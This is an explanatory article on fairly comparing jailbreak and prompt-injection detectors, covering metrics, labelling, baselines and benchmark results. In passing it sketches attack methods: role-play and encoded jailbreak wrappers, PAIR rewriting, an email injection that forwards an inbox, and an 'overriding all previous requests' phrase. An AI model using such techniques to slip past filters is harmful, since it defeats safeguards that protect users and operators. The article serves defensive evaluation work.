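# How to compare jailbreak detectors fairly: baselines, data, metrics and reporting

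## What jailbreak detectors do and how they are scored

A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a language model give help it normally refuses, such as instructions for building a bomb. Some jailbreaks wrap the request in role-play or fiction. Others split it into harmless-looking pieces, or append gibberish that an algorithm has tuned until the model complies. Training alone has not made models refuse all of these, so many applications add a separate check, called a jailbreak detector, that labels a prompt as an attack or as harmless so that the application can block the attacks.

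A paper that introduces a jailbreak detector nearly always includes a table in which the new detector beats several older ones. Readers need to know what type of detector is in each row and what each column measures to judge the table.

### Where a detector sits and what it returns

Most detectors read only the prompt, before it reaches the main model. If they block it, the main model never runs, which saves compute. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak defences, distinguishes these from detectors that read the model's response. Checking the response can catch an attack that looked harmless as a prompt, but only after the model has written something. A smaller group of detectors reads the model's internal signals while it processes the prompt. This requires access to the model's internals, so customers who use a closed model over the internet cannot run these detectors.

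A detector outputs either a score or a verdict. In Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* documentation, the text "Hello, world!" scores 0.001, and a text that orders the model to ignore its instructions and then asks for something unsafe scores 1.000. Llama Guard 4, a larger Meta model, instead generates text that classifies the content as safe or unsafe and lists any categories it violates, according to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* page.

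A detector's verdict is often based on a score. Google's ShieldGemma, for example, answers Yes or No, and *DARWIN* (2026), a paper on evolving jailbreaks and guardrails, decides between them by comparing the probabilities of the two words. Evaluators who have access to those probabilities can use them as a score, which lets them compute measures that they couldn't from the Yes or No answer alone.

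### The families of detectors

**Standard filters** are simple checks such as a keyword list, a pattern rule or a perplexity limit. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model, and it is high for gibberish. In *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, a benchmark of 15 defences, Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) built a perplexity filter with the small language model GPT-2. They set its limit at the highest perplexity among the prompts in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, so the filter flags any prompt with higher perplexity. It is unlikely to catch a fluent role-play prompt, and Wang and colleagues describe the method as useful only against attacks with unreadable text.

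**Classical classifiers** learn from word counts. Zizzo and colleagues trained a random forest on single words and punctuation marks, so it has no information about word order. A random forest is a large set of decision trees that vote. Retraining it when a new kind of attack appears takes very little compute.

**Transformer classifiers** are small pretrained text models that developers fine-tune to label prompts. A current example is Llama Prompt Guard 2, which comes in versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters. It can process at most 512 tokens (word pieces) at a time, so Meta recommends splitting longer prompts into segments. Its single "malicious" label covers both jailbreaks and prompt injection. Prompt injection is text that tries to replace the instructions an application gave its model.

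**Hybrid detectors** combine two or more kinds of component, such as a transformer and hand-written rules about a prompt's structure. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) argues for them because a detector has to distinguish the structure of an attack from merely suspicious vocabulary, and because explicit rules let an operator see why it flagged a prompt. It acknowledges that nobody yet knows how such combinations compare with strong transformer classifiers outside a single benchmark. A recent example is ML Routing, which performed best overall on prompt injection in *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026).

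**Guardrail models** are language models that developers release to screen prompts or responses. Most detect harmful content in general, with jailbreaks as one category among many. For example, IBM documents a jailbreak criterion for its Granite Guardian family. The sample prompt asks the model to play a bad doctor who makes mean comments and to diagnose a headache. Granite Guardian outputs "yes", which means it classifies the prompt as a jailbreak.

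This family has grown quickly. Qwen (2025) announced Qwen3Guard, which classifies prompts and responses and adds a risk level, in September 2025. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard followed in October 2025. It reasons from a policy that the user supplies, according to *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), which also tests it on prompt injections. Shieldstral followed in August 2026. According to Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*, the user writes the policy as a yes/no question, and the model's probabilities for the two answers become a continuous score. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, dates YuFeng-XGuard to 2026. The table lists models that appear in comparisons from the second half of 2026 or that vendors currently offer.

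| Guardrail model | Parameters | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | Safe or unsafe, with violated categories |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 0.6, 4 or 8 billion | A safety label with a risk level and category |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 | 8 billion | Yes or no against a written criterion |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 or 120 billion | A label under the user's policy, after reasoning |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | 4 billion | A safety label, with optional reasoning and categories |
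| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason | 0.6 or 8 billion | A risk code, then an explanation |
| Shieldstral 1.0 | 3 billion | A continuous score |

**LLM judges** are general-purpose language models prompted to classify other prompts. In *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, Artificial Analysis gave OpenAI's gpt-oss models its own short classifier instruction and tested them alongside specialized guardrail models. It calls these results exploratory because they depend on an instruction that OpenAI didn't write. The two categories are close here, since the guardrail model gpt-oss-safeguard is a further-trained version of gpt-oss.

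**Activation probes** are small classifiers that use the internal signals of the language model they protect. The probe in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) takes signals the model has already computed while processing the prompt, compresses them, and applies a linear formula. This adds very little computation because no second model has to run.

### Counting right and wrong decisions

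For every family of detector, each decision has one of four outcomes. An attack is a true positive if the detector flags it and a false negative, or miss, if the detector lets it through. A benign prompt is one that the detector should let through. It is a false positive, or false alarm, if the detector flags it and a true negative if the detector lets it through.

In an invented test set of 1,000 prompts, 100 are attacks and 900 are benign. A detector flags 80 of the attacks and 45 of the benign prompts.

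| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 80 true positives | 20 false negatives | 100 |
| Benign prompts | 45 false positives | 855 true negatives | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The usual measures all come from these four counts:

| Measure | What it is | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate (TPR), or recall | Share of attacks that the detector flags | 80 / 100 | 80% |
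| False-positive rate (FPR) | Share of benign prompts that it flags | 45 / 900 | 5% |
| Precision | Share of flagged prompts that are attacks | 80 / 125 | 64% |
| Accuracy | Share of all decisions that are right | (80 + 855) / 1,000 | 93.5% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80) | 0.71 |

The same detector has excellent accuracy but mediocre precision, because benign prompts outnumber attacks nine to one in this set. Even with an FPR of only 5%, more than a third of its alarms are false.

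Accuracy is the easiest of these to misread. A detector that flags nothing would get 90% here, because 900 of the 1,000 prompts are benign. The main test set of Zizzo and colleagues held 9,543 benign prompts and 1,844 malicious ones, so flagging nothing would have scored 9,543 / 11,387, or about 0.838. OpenAI's moderation service reached 0.865 on that set while catching only 17% of the attacks. The perplexity filter got 0.771, which is lower than the score for flagging nothing.

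Detectors with similar accuracy can also make very different errors. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* reports accuracies of 81.53% for a transformer classifier from ProtectAI and 82.65% for ML Routing on a set of prompt injections and benign prompts. The classifier stopped 40.79% of the attacks and ML Routing stopped 90.38%. Since their accuracies are so close, ML Routing must have raised many more false alarms.

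F1 ignores true negatives, so many easy benign prompts cannot inflate it in the same way. It uses the harmonic mean of precision and recall because that stays close to the lower of the two. A detector that flags all 1,000 prompts has a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.10. The ordinary average of those is 0.55, whereas F1 is 0.18. One weakness of F1 is that it changes with the share of attacks in the test set.

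Papers use other names for the same quantities. "Specificity" is the share of benign prompts that pass, or 1 minus the FPR. "False-negative rate" is 1 minus the TPR, and Wang and colleagues call this the "pass guardrail rate" when the detector reads prompts. "Attack success rate" is defined differently in Wang and colleagues' paper and the hybrid-detector paper, so the two papers' numbers are not comparable. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it gets past the detector and also draws a harmful response from the model. The hybrid-detector paper reports 100% minus the share of attacks stopped, regardless of how the model would have responded.

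### Thresholds and AUROC

A detector that returns a score needs a threshold, and the application treats any prompt that scores at or above it as an attack. Every count in the last section depends on the threshold.

Suppose a detector scores ten prompts. The four attacks get 0.97, 0.88, 0.61 and 0.34. The one at 0.34 is a harmful request inside a quiet, well-written short story. The six benign prompts get 0.72, 0.45, 0.20, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.02. The one at 0.72 comes from a novelist who wants dialogue for a boastful hacker.

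| Threshold | Attacks flagged | Benign prompts flagged | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 75% | 17% |
| 0.3 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 6 | 100% | 33% |

Each row is an operating point, which is the detector's TPR and FPR at one threshold. Only the threshold changes between rows. The novelist's prompt scores higher than the short story, so any threshold low enough to catch the story also blocks the novelist. No threshold classifies both correctly.

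AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random benign prompt, with a tie counting as half.

The four attacks and six benign prompts in the example form 24 pairs of one attack and one benign prompt. The attacks at 0.97 and 0.88 outscore all six benign prompts, the one at 0.61 outscores five, and the one at 0.34 outscores four. The attack therefore scores higher in 21 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.875. A detector that scores at random gets about 0.5, and one that scores every attack above every benign prompt gets 1. The activation probe in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* reached 0.993 on a test with hard benign prompts, which are harmless but resemble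 attacks. An off-the-shelf ProtectAI classifier got 0.709 on the same test.

AUROC can only be computed from scores, so a comparison that mixes detector families tends to be missing some AUROC values. Eight of the 15 defences in the benchmark by Zizzo and colleagues have no AUROC, including Llama Guard 2, Granite Guardian 3.0 and the perplexity filter.

AUROC also doesn't measure whether a detector's threshold is sensible. In that benchmark, the random forest and BERT, an early transformer classifier, have nearly equal AUROCs (0.990 and 0.994), but their F1 scores are 0.762 and 0.943. The random forest had a precision of 0.995 but caught only 62% of the attacks, as one would expect if its threshold were set too high. A lower threshold would probably have closed part of the gap in F1, but the published figures don't show how much.

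### Why a comparison is easy to bias

The person comparing detectors has usually built one of them, and also chooses the thresholds, the baselines (the detectors the new one is compared with) and the test data. If developers tune the new detector's threshold but leave the baselines at their default thresholds, they can produce a gap in F1 much like the one between BERT and the random forest.

The other two choices matter just as much, as a comparison of 35 released guards shows. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) tests its own guardrail model and 34 others on 19 groups of benchmarks, then combines the 19 group scores with a geometric mean, so a score near zero in one group pulls the total towards zero. The larger Llama Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.0006, against 0.7432 for the new model. Most of the groups test for harmful content in general, which Llama Prompt Guard 2 was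 not made to find, so a table with only that baseline would show a large gap that means very little.

The new model scored 0.7432 on all 19 groups, ranking third of the 35. But its developers had written three of those groups and used them during development. On the 16 public groups, it scored 0.7153 and ranked fifth. Oblakov and colleagues publish both rankings, though every number in their table would still have been correct if they had published only the higher one.

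## Defining the attack and labelling the prompts

Llama Prompt Guard 2 scored close to zero in the comparison of 35 guards because most of the tests were for something it was not designed to detect. Comparisons supposedly limited to jailbreaks have the same problem, since papers use "jailbreak" for at least three kinds of prompt.

A harmful request is a plain request for something the model should refuse, and a jailbreak is the same request worded to get past the refusal. A prompt injection targets the application's instructions and doesn't have to include a request for anything dangerous. For example, an email with a hidden line telling a mail assistant to forward the inbox to a new address is an injection, but a filter for harmful content would not flag it.

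### Results by attack category

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) sorted 18 public datasets (about 105,000 prompts) by type of attack and ran several released detectors on them. The table gives the share of prompts each detector flagged. The LLM judge is Llama 3.1 8B with a short instruction.

| Category | Llama Guard 3 | Prompt Guard 2 | ProtectAI v2 | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 97.4% | 36.7% | 0.0% | 85.8% |
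| Jailbreaks | 28.9% | 48.5% | 73.6% | 60.0% |
| Injections in emails and documents | 27.4% | 37.3% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| Injections in tool output | Cannot process | Cannot process | Not listed separately | 21.5% |
| Password extraction | 15.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 31.8% |
| Benign prompts (false alarms) | 3.0% | 0.4% | 4.2% | 4.4% |

Llama Guard catches nearly every plain harmful request but misses seven in ten jailbreaks. Prompt Guard 2 catches more jailbreaks but far fewer plain harmful requests. Different thresholds can't explain Prompt Guard 2's lead on jailbreaks, because it also raises fewer false alarms. If its threshold were lowered until it flagged 3.0% of benign prompts, as Llama Guard does, it would catch at least as many jailbreaks as it does now.

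ProtectAI's detector is a prompt-injection classifier, so its 0% detection rate on harmful requests is correct by its own definition: a bare question about bombs doesn't try to override anything. Its 8.0% detection rate on injections in emails and documents is more worrying, because that is much closer to the task it was built for.

I would be careful with the two perfect scores on password extraction. Every prompt in that category includes the same system instruction to guard a secret password, and the benign datasets have nothing like it. A detector that flagged every prompt containing that instruction would score 100% without using the text of the attack.

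Fomin's own detector, an activation probe tested on datasets it had not trained on, has more even detection rates. At its default threshold, it catches 69.7% of harmful requests, 71.2% of jailbreaks and 66.7% of indirect injections (those in emails and documents), with a false-positive rate of 6.8%. When false-positive rates are matched, the probe catches more indirect injections than Llama Guard and the LLM judge, but fewer than Prompt Guard 2. At Prompt Guard 2's false-positive rate of 0.4%, the probe catches 20.5% of them and Prompt Guard 2 catches 37.3%, although Fomin writes in the introduction that the probe beats all three.

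A wrong category label can also decide who wins a table. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* files two datasets under "jailbreaking": AdvBench, which consists of plain harmful requests, and DAN, a collection of jailbreaks that people posted online. An older ProtectAI classifier flagged 0.58% of AdvBench, or 3 of 520 prompts, and 73.67% of DAN. The paper's discussion attributes the AdvBench result to task misalignment, which seems right, but the table still presents it as a 99.42% success rate for jailbreaks. With AdvBench moved to a column of its own, DAN is the only jailbreak test left. There the paper's ML Routing catches 85.69% and loses to NeMoGuard, a specialised jailbreak detector, at 96.44%. (NeMoGuard had trained on DAN prompts, so that isn't a clean win either.)

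### Varying harm and wording separately

If every attack in a test set uses a jailbreak template and every benign prompt is an ordinary question, a detector that only recognises templates will get a perfect score. The test set also needs harmful requests without templates and harmless questions inside templates to reveal this weakness.

Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, built a benchmark called BELLS on this idea. Its two axes are harm, with 330 benign, 330 borderline and 330 harmful prompts, and wording, which is either plain or jailbreak. They produced more than 5,000 jailbreak versions by scrambling the text (Base64, reversed letters), inserting it into role-play templates, and using PAIR, a method in which one language model keeps rewriting a request to get it past another.

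Some specialised detectors did very badly on plain harmful prompts. LLM Guard, a ProtectAI toolkit, caught none in nine of the eleven harm categories and one prompt in 30 in each of the other two. Meta's Prompt Guard, in the version available in early 2025, caught none in six categories and never more than 20%. In jailbreak wording, LLM Guard caught 79.9% of harmful prompts and Prompt Guard 54.5%. GPT-4, which simply had to answer whether a prompt was harmful, scored about 87% on both kinds of wording. (The paper's summary table appears to have the headings of its two detection columns swapped. The category rates for Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, on plain harmful prompts average 66.5%, which is the figure in the "adversarial" column.)

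A blog post about the benchmark, also called *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, reports that most of the specialised systems made the opposite error, flagging anything inside a jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe.

The successor benchmark, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), measured this error. It wrapped each of 620 harmful and 100 harmless requests in a jailbreak scenario, such as a role-play, a thought experiment or an order from a made-up authority.

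| Detector | Flagged, harmful request inside | Flagged, harmless request inside |
|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| PIGuard | 91.3% | 94.0% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2, 22 million parameters | 70.5% | 70.0% |
| LLM Guard | 51.9% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.2 as LLM judge | 95.0% | 19.0% |
| GPT-5-mini as LLM judge | 92.4% | 7.0% |

The request inside the scenario makes almost no difference to the four specialised detectors. With only 100 harmless prompts, the figures in the right-hand column are uncertain by up to ten points either way, but that is too small to explain the contrast with the LLM judges.

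Averages over several datasets need more care. Lakera Guard's overall false-positive rate on jailbreak-shaped prompts is 81.9%, the mean of 53.6%, 95.9% and 96.2% on three datasets. The 95.9% comes from 836 prompts that all wrap the same harmless sentence. The 53.6% comes from 100 different harmless requests, so it is probably the better estimate, although it covers fewer kinds of wrapper.

### Labelling the difficult prompts

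Whether flagging those harmless scenarios counts as a false alarm depends on the labelling rule. Waibl and colleagues label them benign because they want to measure harmful intent. Mariaccia and colleagues leave them out of their overall score because jailbreak wording, they argue, makes even a harmless question ambiguous. A third option is to count them as attacks, which would turn Lakera Guard's 94 false alarms into detections and the 81 harmless prompts that GPT-5.2 let through into misses.

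If a jailbreak is a prompt written to get help that the model normally refuses, a request for a hot chocolate recipe inside a jailbreak template isn't one. An abuse team might still reasonably want to see it, since a person who pastes a known template around a harmless question may be testing whether the template gets through. Labelling such prompts either as jailbreaks or as benign is defensible, provided evaluators choose the rule before they see the results.

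Some prompts fit two definitions. In *JavelinGuard*, Datta and Rajasekar (2025) report that the WildGuardTest benchmark labels as a jailbreak a prompt that asks for help translating a historical novel for a class, then tells the model to treat this as its default mode, "overriding all previous requests". They call the label an error because the purpose is academic, though they also develop a commercial detector and so have a stake in the answer. I agree that the prompt isn't a jailbreak, because models don't refuse to translate novels. But its last sentence looks like an attempt at prompt injection. The simplest solution is to let a prompt carry more than one label.

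Toxic prompts raise the same issue. Datta and Rajasekar distinguish toxicity from jailbreaks and count only 204 of the 10,165 prompts in ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, as positive. Under these labels, a guardrail model that flags a merely abusive message is charged with a false alarm, even though its developers built it to flag such messages.

Failed jailbreak attempts should still be labelled as attacks. Waibl and colleagues include jailbreak patterns without checking whether they work on any particular model, because a detector's job is to block whatever could be dangerous. Labels based on success would also change whenever the application switched to another model.

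Whether an attack succeeded is hard to judge. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) manually checked 40 model responses that HarmBench's automated evaluation had marked as harmful, and only 3 met a stricter test of actionable harm. The sample is small, but the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for that proportion is still only about 20%. They therefore interpret a detector's TPR as the share of attack prompts it detects, and make no claim about how much harm it prevents.

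Who assigns the labels can also affect the ranking. For BELLS, GPT-4 proposed labels and two AI safety experts reviewed them. Both experts had to agree on borderline and harmful labels, and they settled disagreements by discussion. GPT-4 then ranked first, scoring 0.926 against 0.896 for Grok 2. Mariaccia and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 may have had a slight advantage, and the gap of 0.03 is small enough for that to matter. For the plain requests in BELLS-O, two authors approved every prompt and revisited disagreements together. The paper lists the lack of independent raters and agreement figures as a limitation.

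Detector results can also show which labels to audit. In BELLS's "expert advice" category, no system flagged more than 46.7% of the prompts labelled harmful. GPT-4 flagged 30% of them, compared with at least 70% in every other category. These prompts may be difficult to detect, but it seems at least as likely that BELLS applies a stricter standard for harmful advice than others do. Evaluators should reread the category's 30 harmful prompts before counting the unflagged ones as misses.

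### A procedure

Evaluators should write the definition before running any detector, and it should be specific enough to settle the cases above. For a jailbreak comparison, it could read: "An attack is a prompt that seeks help the model should refuse, in wording meant to get past the refusal, whether or not it works. Harmless requests in jailbreak wording are benign. Harmful requests without such wording are scored separately."

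Two people should then label the same sample independently, without seeing any detector's output. The paper should report how often they agreed before any discussion, and who settled the disagreements. If they disagree a lot, the definition probably needs another sentence.

The next step is to map each detector's output to the definition. The developer's documentation is a better guide than the name of a detector or dataset. For example, about a third of Fomin's jailbreaks come from a dataset called "prompt_injections".

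| Detector | Output that counts as a flag | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Prompt injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | "Unsafe" | In scope | In scope, through the harmful content | Out of scope |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | "Malicious" | Out of scope | In scope | In scope |
| ProtectAI v1 | "Injection" | Out of scope | Out of scope | In scope |
| LLM judge | Set by its instruction | Depends | Depends | Depends |

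Small decisions about how to map a detector's labels to "harmful" or "safe" can change its results substantially. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "Controversial", which Waibl and colleagues count as harmful. With that mapping, the 8-billion-parameter model catches 94.9% of plain harmful requests. It would catch 82.3% if "Controversial" counted as safe.

An LLM judge's instruction determines what it counts as an attack. Waibl and colleagues asked every judge whether a prompt was harmful, even on the prompt-injection datasets. The best judge caught 69.2% of the injections, while PIGuard caught 92.1%. They note that an instruction about injection might have narrowed the gap, so this result is weak evidence about whether LLM judges can detect injections.

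The next step is to mark the cells where a detector does not apply. Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2 cannot represent the tool descriptions in agent conversations, so Fomin leaves their cells for tool-output attacks blank. Entering zeros would have been unfair, because Prompt Guard 2's average would fall from 55.6% over the four attack categories it can process to 44.5% over five. ProtectAI, by contrast, can process plain harmful requests but isn't meant to flag them. Its score on these requests is worth reporting, because a buyer may not realise how little the detector covers, but it should be marked "out of scope" and left out of any average.

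Finally, evaluators should report results separately for each attack type, including each type of jailbreak, because an average can hide large differences. Tehabsim and colleagues tested a detector called MTK, which compares a prompt's internal signals with those of stored examples. With Llama 3 as the protected model, MTK caught 74.2% of attacks on average across twelve families. It caught 95.2% of one family that appends machine-tuned text to the request, but only 0.2% of another family that also appends text.

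### When a buyer wants a single score

The obvious objection is that customers want one filter for everything, and a score to choose it by, rather than a detector for each category. Mariaccia and colleagues likewise treat misuse detection as one general ability. They tested jailbreak detectors on plain harmful requests because a deployed filter has to handle both. I think this is a fair test if a vendor sells its product as a complete filter, and the vendor can't then dismiss poor results on plain harmful requests as out of scope.

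The single BELLS score is harder to defend because very different detectors can get the same score. It gives a quarter of the weight to the detection rate on jailbreaks, a quarter to the detection rate on plain harmful prompts, and half to the share of plain benign prompts that pass. A detector that flags nothing therefore gets 0.50. LLM Guard gets 0.70 by catching about 80% of the jailbreaks and almost none of the plain harmful prompts, with no false alarms. A detector that caught 40% of each, also with no false alarms, would get 0.70 as well.

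The right weights also depend on the buyer. In Fomin's results, Llama Guard leads Prompt Guard 2 by 60.7 points on plain harmful requests and trails it by 19.6 on jailbreaks. If an application faces a mixture of the two, Llama Guard catches more attacks in total when plain harmful requests make up more than about 24% of them (19.6 / (60.7 + 19.6)). Below that, Prompt Guard 2 catches more. Buyers need the separate figures, not just someone else's weighted average, to do this calculation for their own traffic.

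BELLS-O, which shares an author with the original benchmark, has a separate leaderboard for each task and no composite score. A buyer who needs a single score can compute one from the separate results, using weights chosen in advance.

The separate results also show when two detectors are worth combining. If an application blocked every prompt that either Llama Guard or Prompt Guard 2 flagged, it would catch at least 97.4% of Fomin's harmful requests and at least 48.5% of the jailbreaks. Its false-positive rate would be at most 3.4%, the sum of the two detectors' rates (3.0% and 0.4%).

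## Choosing the baselines

After defining the attack and labeling the prompts, evaluators can choose which detectors to compare with the new one. A baseline is worth running if its result could show that the claim about the new detector is wrong. The table lists eight kinds of baseline and the question each is used to answer.

| Baseline | Question |
|---|---|
| Constant answer, such as "always benign" | How much of the score comes from the mix of prompts in the test set? |
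| Prompt length or a keyword list | Does an obvious surface feature separate attacks from benign prompts? |
| Perplexity limit | Are the attacks simply unreadable text? |
| Linear model or random forest on word counts | Is vocabulary enough? |
| Transformer classifier fine-tuned on the same data | Does the new design add anything beyond its training data? |
| Released guardrail model | Is the new detector better than one that a buyer can already get? |
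| LLM judge | Does the task need a specialised detector at all? |
| The protected model's own refusals | Does the detector stop attacks that would otherwise have worked? |

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* starts with a baseline that uses word frequencies, then adds keyword flags and hand-written structural rules, and compares the results with text embeddings and fine-tuned transformers. Each step changes very little, so a reader can see where an improvement came from.

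### IBM's comparison of 15 defences

Zizzo and colleagues, at IBM, ran six of the eight kinds in their February 2025 benchmark, leaving out the constant answer and the length or keyword check. (An earlier abstract by Zizzo and colleagues mentions 18 defences, but the paper's tables contain 15.)

The team collected 27 datasets and divided them into 18 "familiar" and nine "unseen" ones. It trained four classifiers of its own on 80% of each familiar dataset and tested on the other 20%. The malicious prompts in the familiar datasets include machine-written harmful requests, jailbreaks posted on Reddit and Discord, and attacks optimised by an algorithm. The team used none of the unseen datasets for training or validation. It removed duplicates within and across datasets and drew at most 2,000 test prompts from each source. The unseen test set contained 10,327 benign and 376 malicious prompts.

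Those 376 prompts come from four small collections. Before duplicates were removed, there were 18 "Do Anything Now" role-play prompts, 79 prompts from the website jailbreakchat.com, 204 from ToxicChat and 100 from MaliciousInstruct. The MaliciousInstruct prompts are plain harmful requests, so about a quarter of the unseen attacks are not jailbreaks as defined in the last section.

The table is sorted by accuracy on the unseen set. It omits Azure AI Content Safety because the paper prints identical figures for it on both sets, which is almost certainly a mistake.

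| Defence | Kind | Recall, familiar | Recall, unseen | Precision, unseen | F1, unseen | Accuracy, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Word counts, trained by IBM | 0.618 | 0.396 | 0.987 | 0.565 | 0.979 |
| GPT-2 | Transformer, trained by IBM | 0.859 | 0.755 | 0.688 | 0.720 | 0.979 |
| LangKit injection detection | Similarity to known jailbreaks | 0.406 | 0.654 | 0.603 | 0.628 | 0.973 |
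| ProtectAI v2 | Released transformer | 0.217 | 0.551 | 0.572 | 0.561 | 0.970 |
| DeBERTa | Transformer, trained by IBM | 0.963 | 0.910 | 0.533 | 0.672 | 0.969 |
| OpenAI Moderation | Moderation service | 0.171 | 0.074 | 0.651 | 0.134 | 0.966 |
| BERT | Transformer, trained by IBM | 0.917 | 0.747 | 0.471 | 0.578 | 0.962 |
| Llama Guard 2 | Guardrail model | 0.733 | 0.497 | 0.453 | 0.474 | 0.961 |
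| Granite Guardian 3.0 | Guardrail model | 0.916 | 0.944 | 0.398 | 0.560 | 0.948 |
| Vicuna-13B refusals | Model's own refusals | 0.637 | 0.457 | 0.159 | 0.236 | 0.896 |
| LangKit proactive defence | Model has to repeat a secret string | 0.665 | 0.614 | 0.139 | 0.226 | 0.853 |
| Perplexity | Perplexity limit | 0.091 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.824 |
| SmoothLLM | Refusals of scrambled copies | 0.745 | 0.559 | 0.096 | 0.163 | 0.799 |
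| NeMo-inspired rail | LLM judge (Vicuna-13B) | 0.847 | 0.519 | 0.029 | 0.056 | 0.380 |

The main result is that the DeBERTa classifier did well on unseen sources. It caught about 342 of the 376 attacks. Granite Guardian 3.0 caught 355, but a larger share of its alarms were false.

The random forest's recall fell from 0.618 to 0.396, and Zizzo and colleagues conclude that it does not generalise well. But a lower threshold would have recovered some of the lost recall, since the random forest's AUROC on the unseen set is 0.951, slightly above BERT's 0.945.

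"Familiar" and "unseen" mean little for the other defences, because their developers may have trained them on any of these sources. ProtectAI's recall rises from 0.217 on familiar attacks to 0.551 on unseen ones, probably because about a third of the familiar attacks come from AART, a set of machine-written harmful requests that its classifier isn't designed to detect.

### What a constant answer scores

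On IBM's unseen set, a detector that never flags anything has an accuracy of 96.5% (10,327 / 10,703), which is higher than eight of the 15 defences. Those eight include BERT (96.2%), Llama Guard 2 (96.1%) and Granite Guardian (94.8%), even though Granite Guardian caught more attacks than any other defence. OpenAI Moderation scores 96.6%, though it caught only 7.4% of the attacks.

F1 has a baseline too, which comes from the opposite constant answer, "always attack". If a test set has N prompts and A of them are attacks, this answer has a recall of 1 and a precision of A / N, so its F1 is 2A / (N + A). On IBM's unseen set, that is 752 / 11,079, or 0.068. The NeMo-inspired rail (0.056) and the perplexity filter (0.001) both score lower.

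A detector that flags every prompt gets a much higher F1 when half the prompts are attacks than when attacks are rare. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested prompt-injection detectors on 3,918 prompts, of which 2,070 were injections. Flagging every prompt gives an F1 of 4,140 / 5,988, or 0.69. Llama Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.539 and the smallest Llama Guard 3 scored 0.569. Neither is a worse filter than one that blocks every user, but readers who see 0.569 without the 0.69 baseline will probably think it mediocre rather than very poor.

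Comparing a detector with a baseline that always gives the same answer can also reveal a bad threshold. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, the test set drawn from the training sources has 109 attacks and 40 benign prompts, so always answering "attack" is right 73.2% of the time. The word-frequency model's accuracy averaged only 60.0%, even though its AUROC was 0.896.

### Length, keywords and perplexity

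A length baseline, which takes a few lines of code, flags any prompt with more words than a cut-off chosen on the training data. Role-play jailbreaks often run to hundreds of words, and the benign prompts in many test sets are one-sentence instructions. If length alone separates the two well, the test set is too easy to support a claim about detecting jailbreaks.

Shire and Kim wrote a keyword detector with patterns for phrases that override instructions, requests for the system prompt, role-play triggers and signs of encoding. It caught only 3.5% of the injections in the main test set, but it flagged hard benign prompts at more than six times that rate (337 of 1,472, or 22.9%). Most of these prompts were harmless discussions of security or AI.

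Keyword flags can hurt detection even when added to a better model. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* added them to its word-frequency model and measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for attacks and benign prompts. On harmful requests mixed with ordinary instructions, macro-F1 rose from 0.496 to 0.563. On injections mixed with harmless prompts that contain trigger words, it fell from 0.808 to 0.621, and the share of injections caught at a 5% false-positive rate fell from 54.5% to 4.7%.

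Perplexity is a useful baseline for a narrower range of attacks. IBM's perplexity filter caught about one of the 376 unseen attacks, as expected, since their sources were full of readable role-play and plain requests. Beating it on such data is not evidence that a detector is good. A paper that claims to detect machine-tuned gibberish should include it, because it is a strong baseline for those attacks.

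### Classifiers trained on the same data

A classifier based on word counts can score almost as well as a transformer. Shire and Kim trained three classifiers on the same 27,093 prompts. The simplest was logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which are word counts that give more weight to rarer words. It reached an F1 of 0.966, compared with 0.983 for DistilBERT (a small transformer) and 0.988 for DeBERTa. A new detector that scored 0.98 on that test would have improved on word counts by only 0.014.

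The ranking of baselines can also change with the subject of the prompts. When Shire and Kim switched to medical, legal, financial and programming prompts, DeBERTa scored 0.960, the word-count model 0.951 and DistilBERT 0.889. DistilBERT caught only 43.5% of the injections in programming language, while the word-count model caught 91.6%. A paper that used DistilBERT as its only trained baseline would have left out the word-count model, which did better here and needs less compute.

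*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* found an even larger reversal with only 694 training prompts. DeBERTa had the best macro-F1 on harmful requests mixed with ordinary instructions (0.753, against 0.496 for word frequencies). On injections mixed with trigger-word prompts, word frequencies had the best score, 0.808. The paper suggests that this second test set contains words that reveal the correct label. If so, the result reflects the test set more than the model.

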